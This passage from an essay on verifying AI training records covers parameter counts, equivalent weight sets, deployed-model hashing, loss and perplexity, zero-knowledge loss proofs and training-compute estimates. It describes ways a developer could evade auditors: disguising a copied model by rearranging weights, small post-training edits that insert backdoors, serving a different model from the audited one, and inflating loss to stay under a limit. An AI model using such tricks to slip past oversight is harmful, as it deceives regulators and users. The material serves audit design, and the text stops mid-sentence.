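Attention compares a query, computed from the current token, with keys computed from earlier tokens. The better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier token's "value" is passed on. A layer therefore needs query, key and value matrices, plus an output matrix that combines the results of all the heads. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists 128 query heads for Llama, each of which works with 128 numbers, so the query matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 columns. To save memory, each group of 16 query heads shares keys and values. This leaves only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so the key and value matrices have 8 × 128 = 1,024 columns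 each.

The feed-forward part has three matrices, each 16,384 by 53,248.

| Part | Calculation | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 16,384 | 0.5369 |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.0336 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.6172 |
| One layer | sum of the above | 3.1877 |
| All layers | 126 × 3.1877 | 401.6 |
| Input and output token tables | 2 × 128,000 × 16,384 | 4.2 |
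| Whole model | | 405.8 |

The normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a convenient range, add only about 4 million more weights. At two bytes per weight, the model should take up about 812 gigabytes, which agrees with the roughly 810 gigabytes given by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Comparing file sizes is a quick way to check the number of weights and their precision together.

Counting the actual matrices is safer than relying on a general formula. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives a common approximation for Llama-type models. The approximation assumes that heads don't share keys and values. With the token tables added, it would give 469 billion weights for Llama 3.1 405B, about 16% too many.

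A correct parameter count is useful for applying rules about model size and for estimating training compute, but it is weak evidence about what the model computes.

### The same shapes can compute a different function

Tenstorrent's *Prove It's Right*, an engineering lesson from the chip company, describes a model that looked correct and wasn't. The project had trained a small language model of 22 million weights on simple children's stories, then converted it to the file format of Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models. The converted model passed four checks:

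- It loaded without errors and had exactly the expected number of weights.
- Its input and output token tables were identical, as they should be in this design.
- Its predictions were fairly confident. Their average uncertainty was 4.75, compared with 10.37 for random guessing among 32,000 tokens.
- It wrote fluent text, beginning with "Once upon a time".

But its loss on held-out text (text kept out of training) was 3.20, and the original model's had been 1.88.

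The cause was a mismatch in how the two programs encode position. Like Llama, the model uses rotary encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys. The training software paired neighbouring numbers, while Hugging Face's software paired each number in the first half of the list with its counterpart in the second half, so in a head of 64 numbers the first went with the 33rd. Both versions have the same matrices with the same shapes, so counting weights couldn't reveal the difference. The standard error of the loss, averaged over eight stretches of text, was about 0.11, which was too small for noise to explain the discrepancy in loss.

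The engineers then deliberately broke a correct version to see which errors would show up in the held-out loss. The correct loss was 1.84. Reversing the order of the keys and values raised it to 7.59, and swapping two of the feed-forward matrices raised it to 2.27. Swapping two normalisation layers changed nothing, because all 13 of these layers still had their starting value of exactly 1 after 3,000 training steps, although the loss curve looked normal. After the engineers fixed this and retrained the model, the layers differed, but swapping two of them raised the loss by less than 0.01. To catch errors this small, the engineers recommend writing a second version of the model independently, from the original source code, and comparing the outputs. The outputs of their own two versions agreed to within about 0.00001.

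Replay would expose a false claim about position encoding, because the wrong pairing produces the wrong gradients. But the Tenstorrent error happened after training, and a Verifier could make the same mistake. If it loads authentic weights into testing software that uses a different convention, it will test a damaged model and probably underestimate what the real one can do. So before testing for dangerous abilities, the Verifier should check that its copy reproduces a loss from the record.

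### Different weights can compute the same function

Conversely, two sets of weights that look very different can be the same model. Because neural networks contain so much redundancy, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) sorts weights into classes whose members all give the same output for every input.

The simplest way to get from one member to another is to reorder the units in a layer, as in the argument about seeds. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists other changes for transformers, such as reordering whole attention heads. A Prover could also double all of a head's query weights and halve its key weights. Attention uses only the product of query and key, which stays the same, just as 3 × 4 = 6 × 2.

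Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out the full set of such changes for attention, under mild conditions. Rotary encoding rules out many of them but still leaves infinitely many equivalent versions. For a head of 128 numbers, it leaves 128 free choices in how to rewrite the queries and keys, compared with 16,384 without it.

The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently two models behave. If an inspector finds a model on a server whose weights look nothing like those in the record, it could still be the recorded model with its parts rearranged. To find out, the inspector would first have to line up the two models. Theus and colleagues do this by matching units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, among other methods. They developed these methods to compare models from separate training runs, and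 nobody seems to have tested them against a Prover trying to disguise a copy.

Equivalent models give the same answers but don't all train in the same way. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that if you multiply a head's query weights by some number and divide its key weights by the same number, the gradients change in the opposite directions. A replay from a rescaled checkpoint would therefore usually miss the next reported checkpoint. Reordering carries through all of training, however, so a reordered history would pass replay unless the starting weights had to come from a public generator. That wouldn't matter for most rules, since the reordered model behaves identically.

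Kim also tested using gradients to judge which parts of a model are important. In one case, Kim took two equivalent versions of a text classifier, which made identical predictions, and removed the 22 attention heads with the smallest gradients from each. The two selections differed in four heads. One of the remaining models was 95% accurate and the other 51%, which is about chance on a task with two possible answers. So a Verifier shouldn't treat the size of a gradient as evidence of what a component does unless it has checked that an equivalent version gives the same result.

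### Weights that do no work

The total number of weights is an upper limit on how many contribute to the model's answers. Some networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that if a unit's input is negative for every possible text, the weights leading out of it could have any values without changing the model's answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights of an expert that the router never selects also have no effect on the answers.

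A Prover that wants its model to seem larger could truthfully count such weights, and replay would pass because they are part of the training code, but the Prover would mislead if it claimed that they all do something. A Verifier can look for such weights by comparing early and late checkpoints, which would have shown that 13 layers of the Tenstorrent model never changed. The Verifier can also remove a component and see whether the outputs change.

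A change shows that the component does something. The absence of a change is less conclusive, because a unit might be inactive on a million test texts and still respond to one rare phrase.

### When the Verifier sees only one chip's share

In Shavit's design, each fingerprint that a chip saves covers only a small part of a large model. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta divided the layers into 16 groups and split each group's matrices across 8 chips, so one copy of the model was spread over 128 chips. Each chip held about 3.2 billion weights on average, less than 1% of the model.

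Shavit calls such a fragment useless on its own, because the Verifier knows neither the other weights nor how many there are. Once the Prover provides a transcript that is supposed to explain the fragment, the Verifier can check whether training as declared produces it in the right place at the right time. A chance match is practically impossible, because a fragment with millions of weights would have far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values even if every weight were rounded to a single bit.

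The remaining risk is a false record that contains the true fragment but differs elsewhere. Shavit argues that this would be about as hard to construct as any other false record. The surrounding layers would have to supply the fragment with the right inputs and gradients at every step, and they would also need a believable training history. Shavit presents this as an intuition and doesn't prove it. Inspecting chips that hold different parts of the model would reduce the reliance on this argument, and fragments from all 128 positions would cover the whole model.

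### Small edits after training

A Prover may also claim that nobody changed the weights after the last training step. If the Verifier allows a tolerance in its replays, it can't fully confirm this, because an edit smaller than the tolerance would pass. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* acknowledges that its tests don't detect such small edits, and that these edits could be enough to insert a backdoor.

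A bit-exact replay of the final segment would expose an edit to even one weight.

Some changes after the last training step are normal. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the final phase of Llama 3's pretraining instead of releasing the last one, and the average isn't identical to any of them. A Verifier that expected the final model to match the last checkpoint would wrongly accuse an honest Prover. The record should therefore include any averaging or other processing, which the Verifier can repeat with little compute.

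### Having the weights is not the same as knowing what the model will do

With the architecture and weights, a Verifier can compute the model's exact response to any input it chooses. It can't try every input, and reading billions of weights doesn't reveal how the model would respond to the rest. Theoretical work shows that some hidden behaviours cannot be found by inspection.

The weights are still very valuable, because they let the Verifier run its own tests instead of relying on results that the Prover selected. Baker and colleagues see a common core in many possible AI agreements, which is that inspectors first have to identify the models, data and code so that they can run the relevant tests on them. A good test result is evidence about the inputs and methods that the testers tried, and it becomes weaker the more the model's real use differs from the tests.

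### Matching the record to the model in use

A Prover could give an authentic record of one model and serve its customers another. The simplest way to rule this out is for the Verifier, or a program it trusts, to hash the deployed weights and compare the result with the hash of the final weights in the transcript.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that works similarly. It trains a model for a developer and signs a record containing hashes of the data and the resulting model. Anyone with a model file can later check it against that record. Hashing is fast. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 computer to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights.

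A matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the Prover's servers are running that file. Shavit suggests that chips answering users' requests could save fingerprints, as they would during training.

The trouble is that hashes can't indicate a near match, and deployed models often differ from the end of training for good reasons.

One reason is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Many quantisation methods also rearrange the weights first so that rounding does less damage. *GaugeQuant* (2026), for example, rotates some of the attention weights without changing the model's outputs at all. Kim lists other common methods that shift scale between neighbouring parts of the model. After such a step, even a direct comparison of the weights could make the two models look unrelated.

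Merging models causes the same problem. In Llama 3's later training stages, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. Developers also train small add-ons separately and merge them into the main weights. If a developer fine-tunes the model after the recorded run, the weights no longer match either, and in that case the model's behaviour may have changed a lot.

The best solution is to record every conversion or merger as another step. The Prover declares the program, its settings and every input model. The Verifier runs the program on the recorded weights in the trusted cluster and compares the hash of the result with that of the deployed copy. These operations usually take far less computation than training, so the Verifier can repeat them in full. As with training, the program has to give bit-exact results.

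Without such a record, the Verifier can only compare how the two models behave. Comparing the texts they write is unreliable. In another Tenstorrent test, the same model wrote different stories on two kinds of chip. At one point it gave " She" a probability of 57% and " Lily" 37%, and small numerical differences were enough to change which word was most likely. Comparing the probabilities the two models give on the same inputs works better. If these are close on many varied texts, the deployed model is very likely a version of the recorded one. But a version with a backdoor would probably pass this test too, unless one of the texts triggered it.

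## What do the training loss and validation loss show?

A Verifier with an authentic training record can recompute the model's loss instead of relying on the Prover's figures. The loss measures precisely how well the model predicts one particular text, but it is a much rougher guide to what the finished model can do.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

For a text in which the model predicts N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the next-token loss is

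L = −(1/N) × [ ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_N) ]

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after reading everything before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 5%, then "like" 40% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91. The loss is their average, 2.61 nats per token.

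Researchers also report the same result in two other forms:

- Perplexity is e^L. Here it is 13.6, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" is just another name for the loss.
- Bits per byte is L ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token). The number 0.693 is ln 2, which converts nats to bits. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes up one byte. The three predicted words and their spaces take up 22 bytes, so the result is 0.51.

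Bits per byte also measures compression. A compression program can use the model's predictions to store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this link between prediction and compression to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. At 0.72 bits per byte, a one-megabyte text would shrink to about 90 kilobytes, not counting the model itself.

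### Why losses per token can mislead

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, and developers use different ones. The following example compares two models on the same megabyte of text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 217,391 |
| Total loss (nats) | 500,000 | 478,261 |
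| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but Model B predicts the text better. B's tokens are harder to predict because each covers more text, but B uses fewer of them for the same text.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If both companies had to report their loss per token, Anthropic's models would seem better at prediction than they are.

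Bits per byte solves this problem as long as both models are tested on the same text, but it doesn't correct for differences in their training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally able model trained mostly on novels. For this reason, Patel and Han compared the datasets in their experiments using benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed text, although the benchmark results were noisier.

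### Recomputing the loss from the record

Training software normally logs the loss at every step, but a Prover could invent a log. To check an entry, the Verifier loads the checkpoint saved just before that step, runs the model on the next declared batch, and averages −ln p over the tokens. The Verifier doesn't need to compute gradients or update weights, so the check takes about a third of the compute of training on the same batch, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

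This works directly only for the step right after a checkpoint. In a run with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the Verifier can check 1% of the logged values this way and must replay a segment to check the others.

The comparison is fairly robust to hardware noise, because rounding differences in individual predictions mostly cancel out in the average. The same averaging makes the loss poor at detecting small falsehoods. For example, a backdoor that affects one input in a million would hardly change the loss.

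The Verifier has to compute the training loss with the weights from before the update, because a model predicts a batch better once it has trained on it, partly by memorising some of it. If a run goes through its data only once, each batch is new to the model when the program logs the loss, so the training loss is almost as good a test of prediction as a validation loss. Repeated documents make it a worse test, and if the run makes many passes over the same data, the training loss can become very low while the model gets no better at predicting new text.

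The training loss also depends on what is in the batches. Code tends to be more predictable than prose, so if a run switches to mostly code near the end, the loss may drop suddenly even if the model has barely improved. Measuring every checkpoint on one fixed validation set removes this effect.

A smooth validation curve is still weak evidence that the record is authentic, because a great many different sets of weights have the same loss. In one experiment, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* tested a false record in which some of the checkpoints had not come from training. The validation loss showed no irregularity. The false checkpoints were exposed by a test of whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it had supposedly just seen, which used only 1% of the data. So a Verifier shouldn't skip a replay just because the curve has no jump.

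### Text the Prover could not have trained on

A validation loss means little if the model trained on the validation text, so the Prover shouldn't choose that text freely. There are two ways to prevent this.

One way to choose the validation set is to order the documents with a seed derived from the dataset's hash and hold out the last ones. If the Prover trains on them anyway, the Verifier should detect the undeclared training when it replays the affected segments.

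A validation set of this kind comes from the Prover's own data, so it shares that data's flaws. If the dataset contains many near-copies of the same articles, some held-out documents will be nearly identical to documents in the training set. If the dataset consists of easy, repetitive text, so does the validation set. And since each Prover has a different validation set, the losses can't be used to compare developers.

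The other way is for the Verifier to choose the text after the Prover has committed to the weights. This prevents the Prover from adjusting the model to the test, and the Verifier can give the same text to several developers. But text that was already on the web may be in the training data, so unpublished documents or articles written after the commitment are safer. Older models are at a disadvantage on new articles because they know nothing about recent events, so these articles work best for comparing models with training data from about the same period.

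### Proving a loss without revealing the weights

On a trusted cluster, the Verifier can simply run the model on the chosen text. zkLLMPoT is for a Prover that won't let the weights leave its own computers. Liang and colleagues designed it as an exchange in a fixed order:

1. The Verifier decides what to measure, such as the next-token loss, and which range of results it will accept.
2. The Prover translates the architecture and the measure into a public set of equations, and commits to the weights.
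3. Only now does the Verifier choose the texts.
4. The Prover runs the model on them and commits to the result and to the intermediate numbers that each layer produced.
5. The Prover shows that every layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights, working backwards from the result to the texts.
6. The Verifier accepts if all these checks pass and the result is in the range.

The statement that the Prover proves is

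v = 𝓛( f_{A,θ}(S) )

Here S is the set of texts, A is the architecture, and θ is the committed weights. The function f is the model's computation, which turns the texts into predictions, and 𝓛 turns those predictions into the number v. For next-token loss, v is the sum of −ln p over the tokens included in the loss, and dividing v by their number gives the usual average loss. The Verifier already knows A and S and learns v, but the weights and the intermediate numbers stay secret.

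The Verifier avoids repeating the model's computation by using a property of polynomials. Each large table of numbers, such as a weight matrix, determines a polynomial that takes the table's values at certain points. If two tables differ anywhere, their polynomials almost certainly differ at a random point, so the Verifier can test a claim about millions of numbers by checking one point. A procedure called sumcheck reduces each matrix multiplication to a few claims about single points. Public lookup tables handle operations other than addition and multiplication, such as exponentials. The only claims left are then about single points of the committed tables, and the Prover opens the commitments at those points. Liang and colleagues calculate that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false v would pass with a probability of roughly 1 in 2¹²⁷.

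The Verifier can also choose a different measure, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people, or the loss on a particular document. An unusually low loss on a document suggests that the model has memorised it.

### How long a proof takes

Liang and colleagues report the following times on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU, for a text of 512 tokens:

| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving | Verifying | Size of the proof |
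|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |

For a model with 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds.

The researchers calculated these times from separate measurements of each type of operation, rather than by timing complete proofs. They ran each operation on synthetic numbers in tables of the right size, then added up the times according to how often each model uses it. For the size comparison that includes the 13-billion-weight model, they estimated some of the figures from curves fitted to other measurements. The proving times also exclude the commitment to the weights, which the Prover makes only once per model. The Prover must commit to the intermediate numbers again for every audit,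 and the paper lists no separate time for this. So 41 to 59 seconds is best read as an estimate of the main cryptographic work, and a real audit would probably take longer.

Committing takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, committing to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 14 to 16 hours, which seems acceptable because the Prover does it only once.

A more practical problem is that 512 tokens is only about a page of text. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats. The average over 512 tokens then has a standard error of about 0.09, which is too large to distinguish two models whose losses differ by 0.05. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the Verifier would need about 40,000 tokens, or 79 texts of this length. At the reported speeds, proving the loss of a model of this size on 79 texts would take 54 to 78 minutes. Tokens in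 the same text aren't independent, so the Verifier should use more texts than this. Using longer texts instead doesn't help much, because part of the work in attention grows with the square of the length.

The proof also applies to a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to integers, because exact proofs of floating-point arithmetic would be much slower. Liang and colleagues consider the rounding error small compared with the differences an audit would look for. As an example, they cite experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99.

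Even a complete proof would show only the outcome of training. A Prover that stole the weights, or trained them on forbidden data, could produce an equally valid proof. Liang and colleagues deliberately left out the training steps because proving all of them would be far too slow for a large model. The Verifier also has to check that the committed weights are those of the model in use, as with a transcript.

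### How well does loss predict capability?

There are good reasons to expect a link between loss and ability. For example, being able to do a calculation helps a model predict its last line. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared many language models' average benchmark scores with how well the models compressed outside texts, and found a nearly linear relationship.

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that training loss falls predictably as the model, the dataset and the compute grow. Developers rely on this pattern when they plan training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

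OpenAI's figures also suggest that models with lower loss are more capable. On its test set of code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That seems right, and it limits how a regulator could use loss. A model with a lower loss is probably more capable in general, but nobody can predict at what loss a model will be able to, for example, find security flaws on its own.

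The link between loss and capability becomes much weaker after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. By comparison, scores on the index, which changes slightly with each revision, rose by less than 12 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

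OpenAI's other models show the same pattern over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, says that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training, the stages after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as an exception. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026), dates the change in OpenAI's capability trend to mid-to-late 2024, well before its models' loss began to fall faster.

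In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The loss started to fall much faster, but two capability indices showed no matching break in their trends. In December METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offered the hypothesis that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question, and how well it uses them affects its score. The pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token of an existing text.

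So if a Verifier finds that two base models (models straight after pretraining) have the same loss, it can't conclude that the finished products are about equally capable.

### What outsiders can learn from OpenAI's loss record

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the slower rate and just under one year at the faster rate. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate.

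The faster decline is surprising because, under scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute normally reduces the loss by less than the last. For example, if every tenfold increase reduced the loss by 10%, it would fall from 1.00 to 0.90, then to 0.81, then to 0.73.

If OpenAI's figures are accurate, outsiders can conclude that its newest base models predict this code much better than its 2025 models did. They can be less sure how much of the change reflects a general improvement, because the later models may have trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's.

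OpenAI acknowledges its held-out dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. The Don't Worry About the Vase post considers this possible but unlikely. It also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were on average 5% longer, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than two years of progress at the slower rate, so a missing correction could make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was. The missing correction wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

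Even perfect measurements don't show why the loss fell. One worrying possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up research on pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss could then have dropped suddenly because OpenAI used its saved-up ideas and compute in quick succession. If so, the fast decline might end once OpenAI has caught up. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

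Authentic training records could help settle this dispute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which the records would make possible. If the newer models simply used far more compute, the drop would be easier to explain. If they didn't, a Verifier could train small models with the old and new data and methods to find out which had improved, much as Patel and Han did with public data and methods. We would probably learn less from the records about how much of the research AI had done, because they describe the training run and not the work that led up to it.

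### When a developer would prefer a higher loss

Developers usually want to report a low loss, but a rule could give them a reason to report a high one. Pachocki has proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A developer close to such a limit would benefit if its model seemed worse at prediction than it was.

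*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the problem using a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss on almost any long text would be infinite, because it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but might miss a subtler version.

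A zero-knowledge proof of the loss would not help here, because the loss really would be high. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. An authentic transcript would give auditors everything they need to do this. They might still struggle to decide what counts as cheating, since a developer can have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

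Larsen and colleagues support such a limit as one measure among several, but they think it's plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's concerns, adds that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. A Verifier enforcing the limit would therefore also need reliable records of reinforcement learning, where deriving the seed from the dataset doesn't work.

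## How much compute and time did the run take?

Lawmakers who want a numerical limit on training have mostly chosen compute rather than loss. A Verifier with an authentic transcript can count a run's compute almost exactly. Finding out how long the run took is harder, partly because people use "training time" for several different quantities.

### Steps, tokens, chip-hours and calendar time

- The number of steps is how often the program updated the weights.
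- The number of tokens processed is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens in each batch. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining, so 1,000 steps processed 16 billion tokens. A document that the program reads twice counts twice.
- Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they worked.
- Calendar time runs from the first step to the last, including crashes and pauses.

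An authentic transcript contains every batch in order, so it shows how many steps and tokens the run took, but not how many chip-hours or how much calendar time. Apart from rounding differences, the same steps lead to the same weights whether the Prover ran them on 8,000 chips for four months or on 16,000 chips for two. The transcript may include timestamps, but they don't prove how long the run took, because the Prover wrote them.

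Commitments can at least put an upper limit on how much calendar time the run took. Suppose the Verifier publishes a random number on 1 March, and the Prover has to mix it into the seed for the starting weights. Training can't have begun before 1 March. If the Prover then sends a hash of the final weights on 1 June, training had finished by then, so it took at most three months.

Proving how many chip-hours a run took requires evidence from the hardware. The fingerprints that chips save in Shavit's design would show which chips worked on the run, and Shavit's framework allows for rules based on chip-hours. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, says that cloud companies also have records of their customers' workloads, although regulators may need new legal powers to see them. A limit in chip-hours, unlike one in FLOP, would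 need frequent revision because newer chips do more work per hour.

### Why training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token

Nearly all of a language model's compute goes to multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. For example, a tiny layer that turns three numbers into two uses a matrix of six weights. For each output, the chip multiplies each of the three inputs by a weight and adds the product to a running total, which takes three multiplications and three additions. The two outputs together take 12 operations, or 2 per weight.

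Training does work of this size three times for every token:

1. The forward pass computes the layer's outputs, at 2 FLOP per weight.
2. The backward pass computes how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, because the layers before it need this. That takes another 2 FLOP per weight.
3. The backward pass also computes how the loss depends on each weight, which takes 2 more.

For a model with N weights that processes D tokens, this gives

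training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The optimizer needs perhaps 10 or 20 further operations to update each weight, but only once per step. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the forward and backward passes take 96 million operations per weight, so the update adds almost nothing to the total.

By the same breakdown, running a finished model takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, because it uses only the forward pass. If a developer fine-tunes a model but freezes some of its weights, each frozen weight takes up to 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the program doesn't compute its gradient.

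### The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An outsider can compare this with what the hardware could have done:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Training is slower than this because chips wait for data and for each other. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that they reach. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would do about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days. This is plausible, since leading models usually train for two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues.

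The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, and the same run would take 136 days at 20% or 45 days at 60%, so a wide range of claims would pass. Developers also often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the 6ND rule, in which case the hardware estimate is not independent of the first estimate. The Verifier could get an independent check by timing a few steps itself on the same kind of cluster.

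Chip-hours set a firm upper limit on compute, even if nobody knows the utilisation. In 68 days, 16,384 H100s can do at most about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). For estimates of 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean would be 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold. A large gap between the estimates would be a reason to investigate.

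The EU's rule is looser. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin.

With an authentic transcript, the Verifier can calculate the compute instead of estimating it, by counting the operations in one step of the declared code and multiplying by the number of steps. The hardware figure is still useful for checking whether the chips did much more work than the transcript accounts for.

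### When the 6ND rule needs adjusting

In a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the weights that are active for each token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, but only about 32 billion are active per token, so each token takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP in training. Counting all the weights would give a result about 31 times too high. The router that chooses the experts adds a little compute.

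Long texts add work that the rule leaves out, because attention compares each token with the ones before it. In a text of T tokens, a token has on average T/2 earlier tokens to look back at. For each of them, a layer does about 2d operations to compare the query with the key and another 2d to add up the values, where d is the number of query heads multiplied by the numbers in each head. With the backward pass, this comes to 6 × T × d FLOP per layer for each token. Relative to the 6N from the basic rule, a model with L layers therefore needs this much extra:

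extra share = L × T × d ÷ N

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and d is 16,384. Attention adds 4% to the compute for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,072 tokens. At about 196,000 tokens, it would double the total. Models that limit how far back attention reaches in most layers, such as Open-1B, avoid much of this extra compute.

Recomputation also makes the chips do more than 6ND FLOP. To save memory, training software often throws away the intermediate results of the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do 8 FLOP per weight per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, which makes sense because it doesn't improve the model. But a Verifier that measures the chips' activity may get a figure up to a third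 higher than the official count.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, although chips can do many more 4-bit operations per second than 32-bit ones. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so counting those two formats equally introduces little error.

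### A running counter with a ceiling

All these methods produce a total after the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a counter that enforces a limit while training is still going on. The Prover commits to a public ceiling, F_max, before it starts. The zero-knowledge proof for step t then also has to show that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t) and F(t) ≤ F_max

F(t) is the total FLOP so far, and f(t) is the FLOP for step t, which follows from the architecture and the batch size. The Verifier sees the total but not the architecture. The proof requires one extra addition and one extra comparison.

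For Llama 3.1 405B, a step with 16 million tokens takes 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a ceiling of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Prover could produce a valid proof for at most about 1.03 million such steps.

The counter relies on the declared sizes, so the Verifier also has to catch false declarations:

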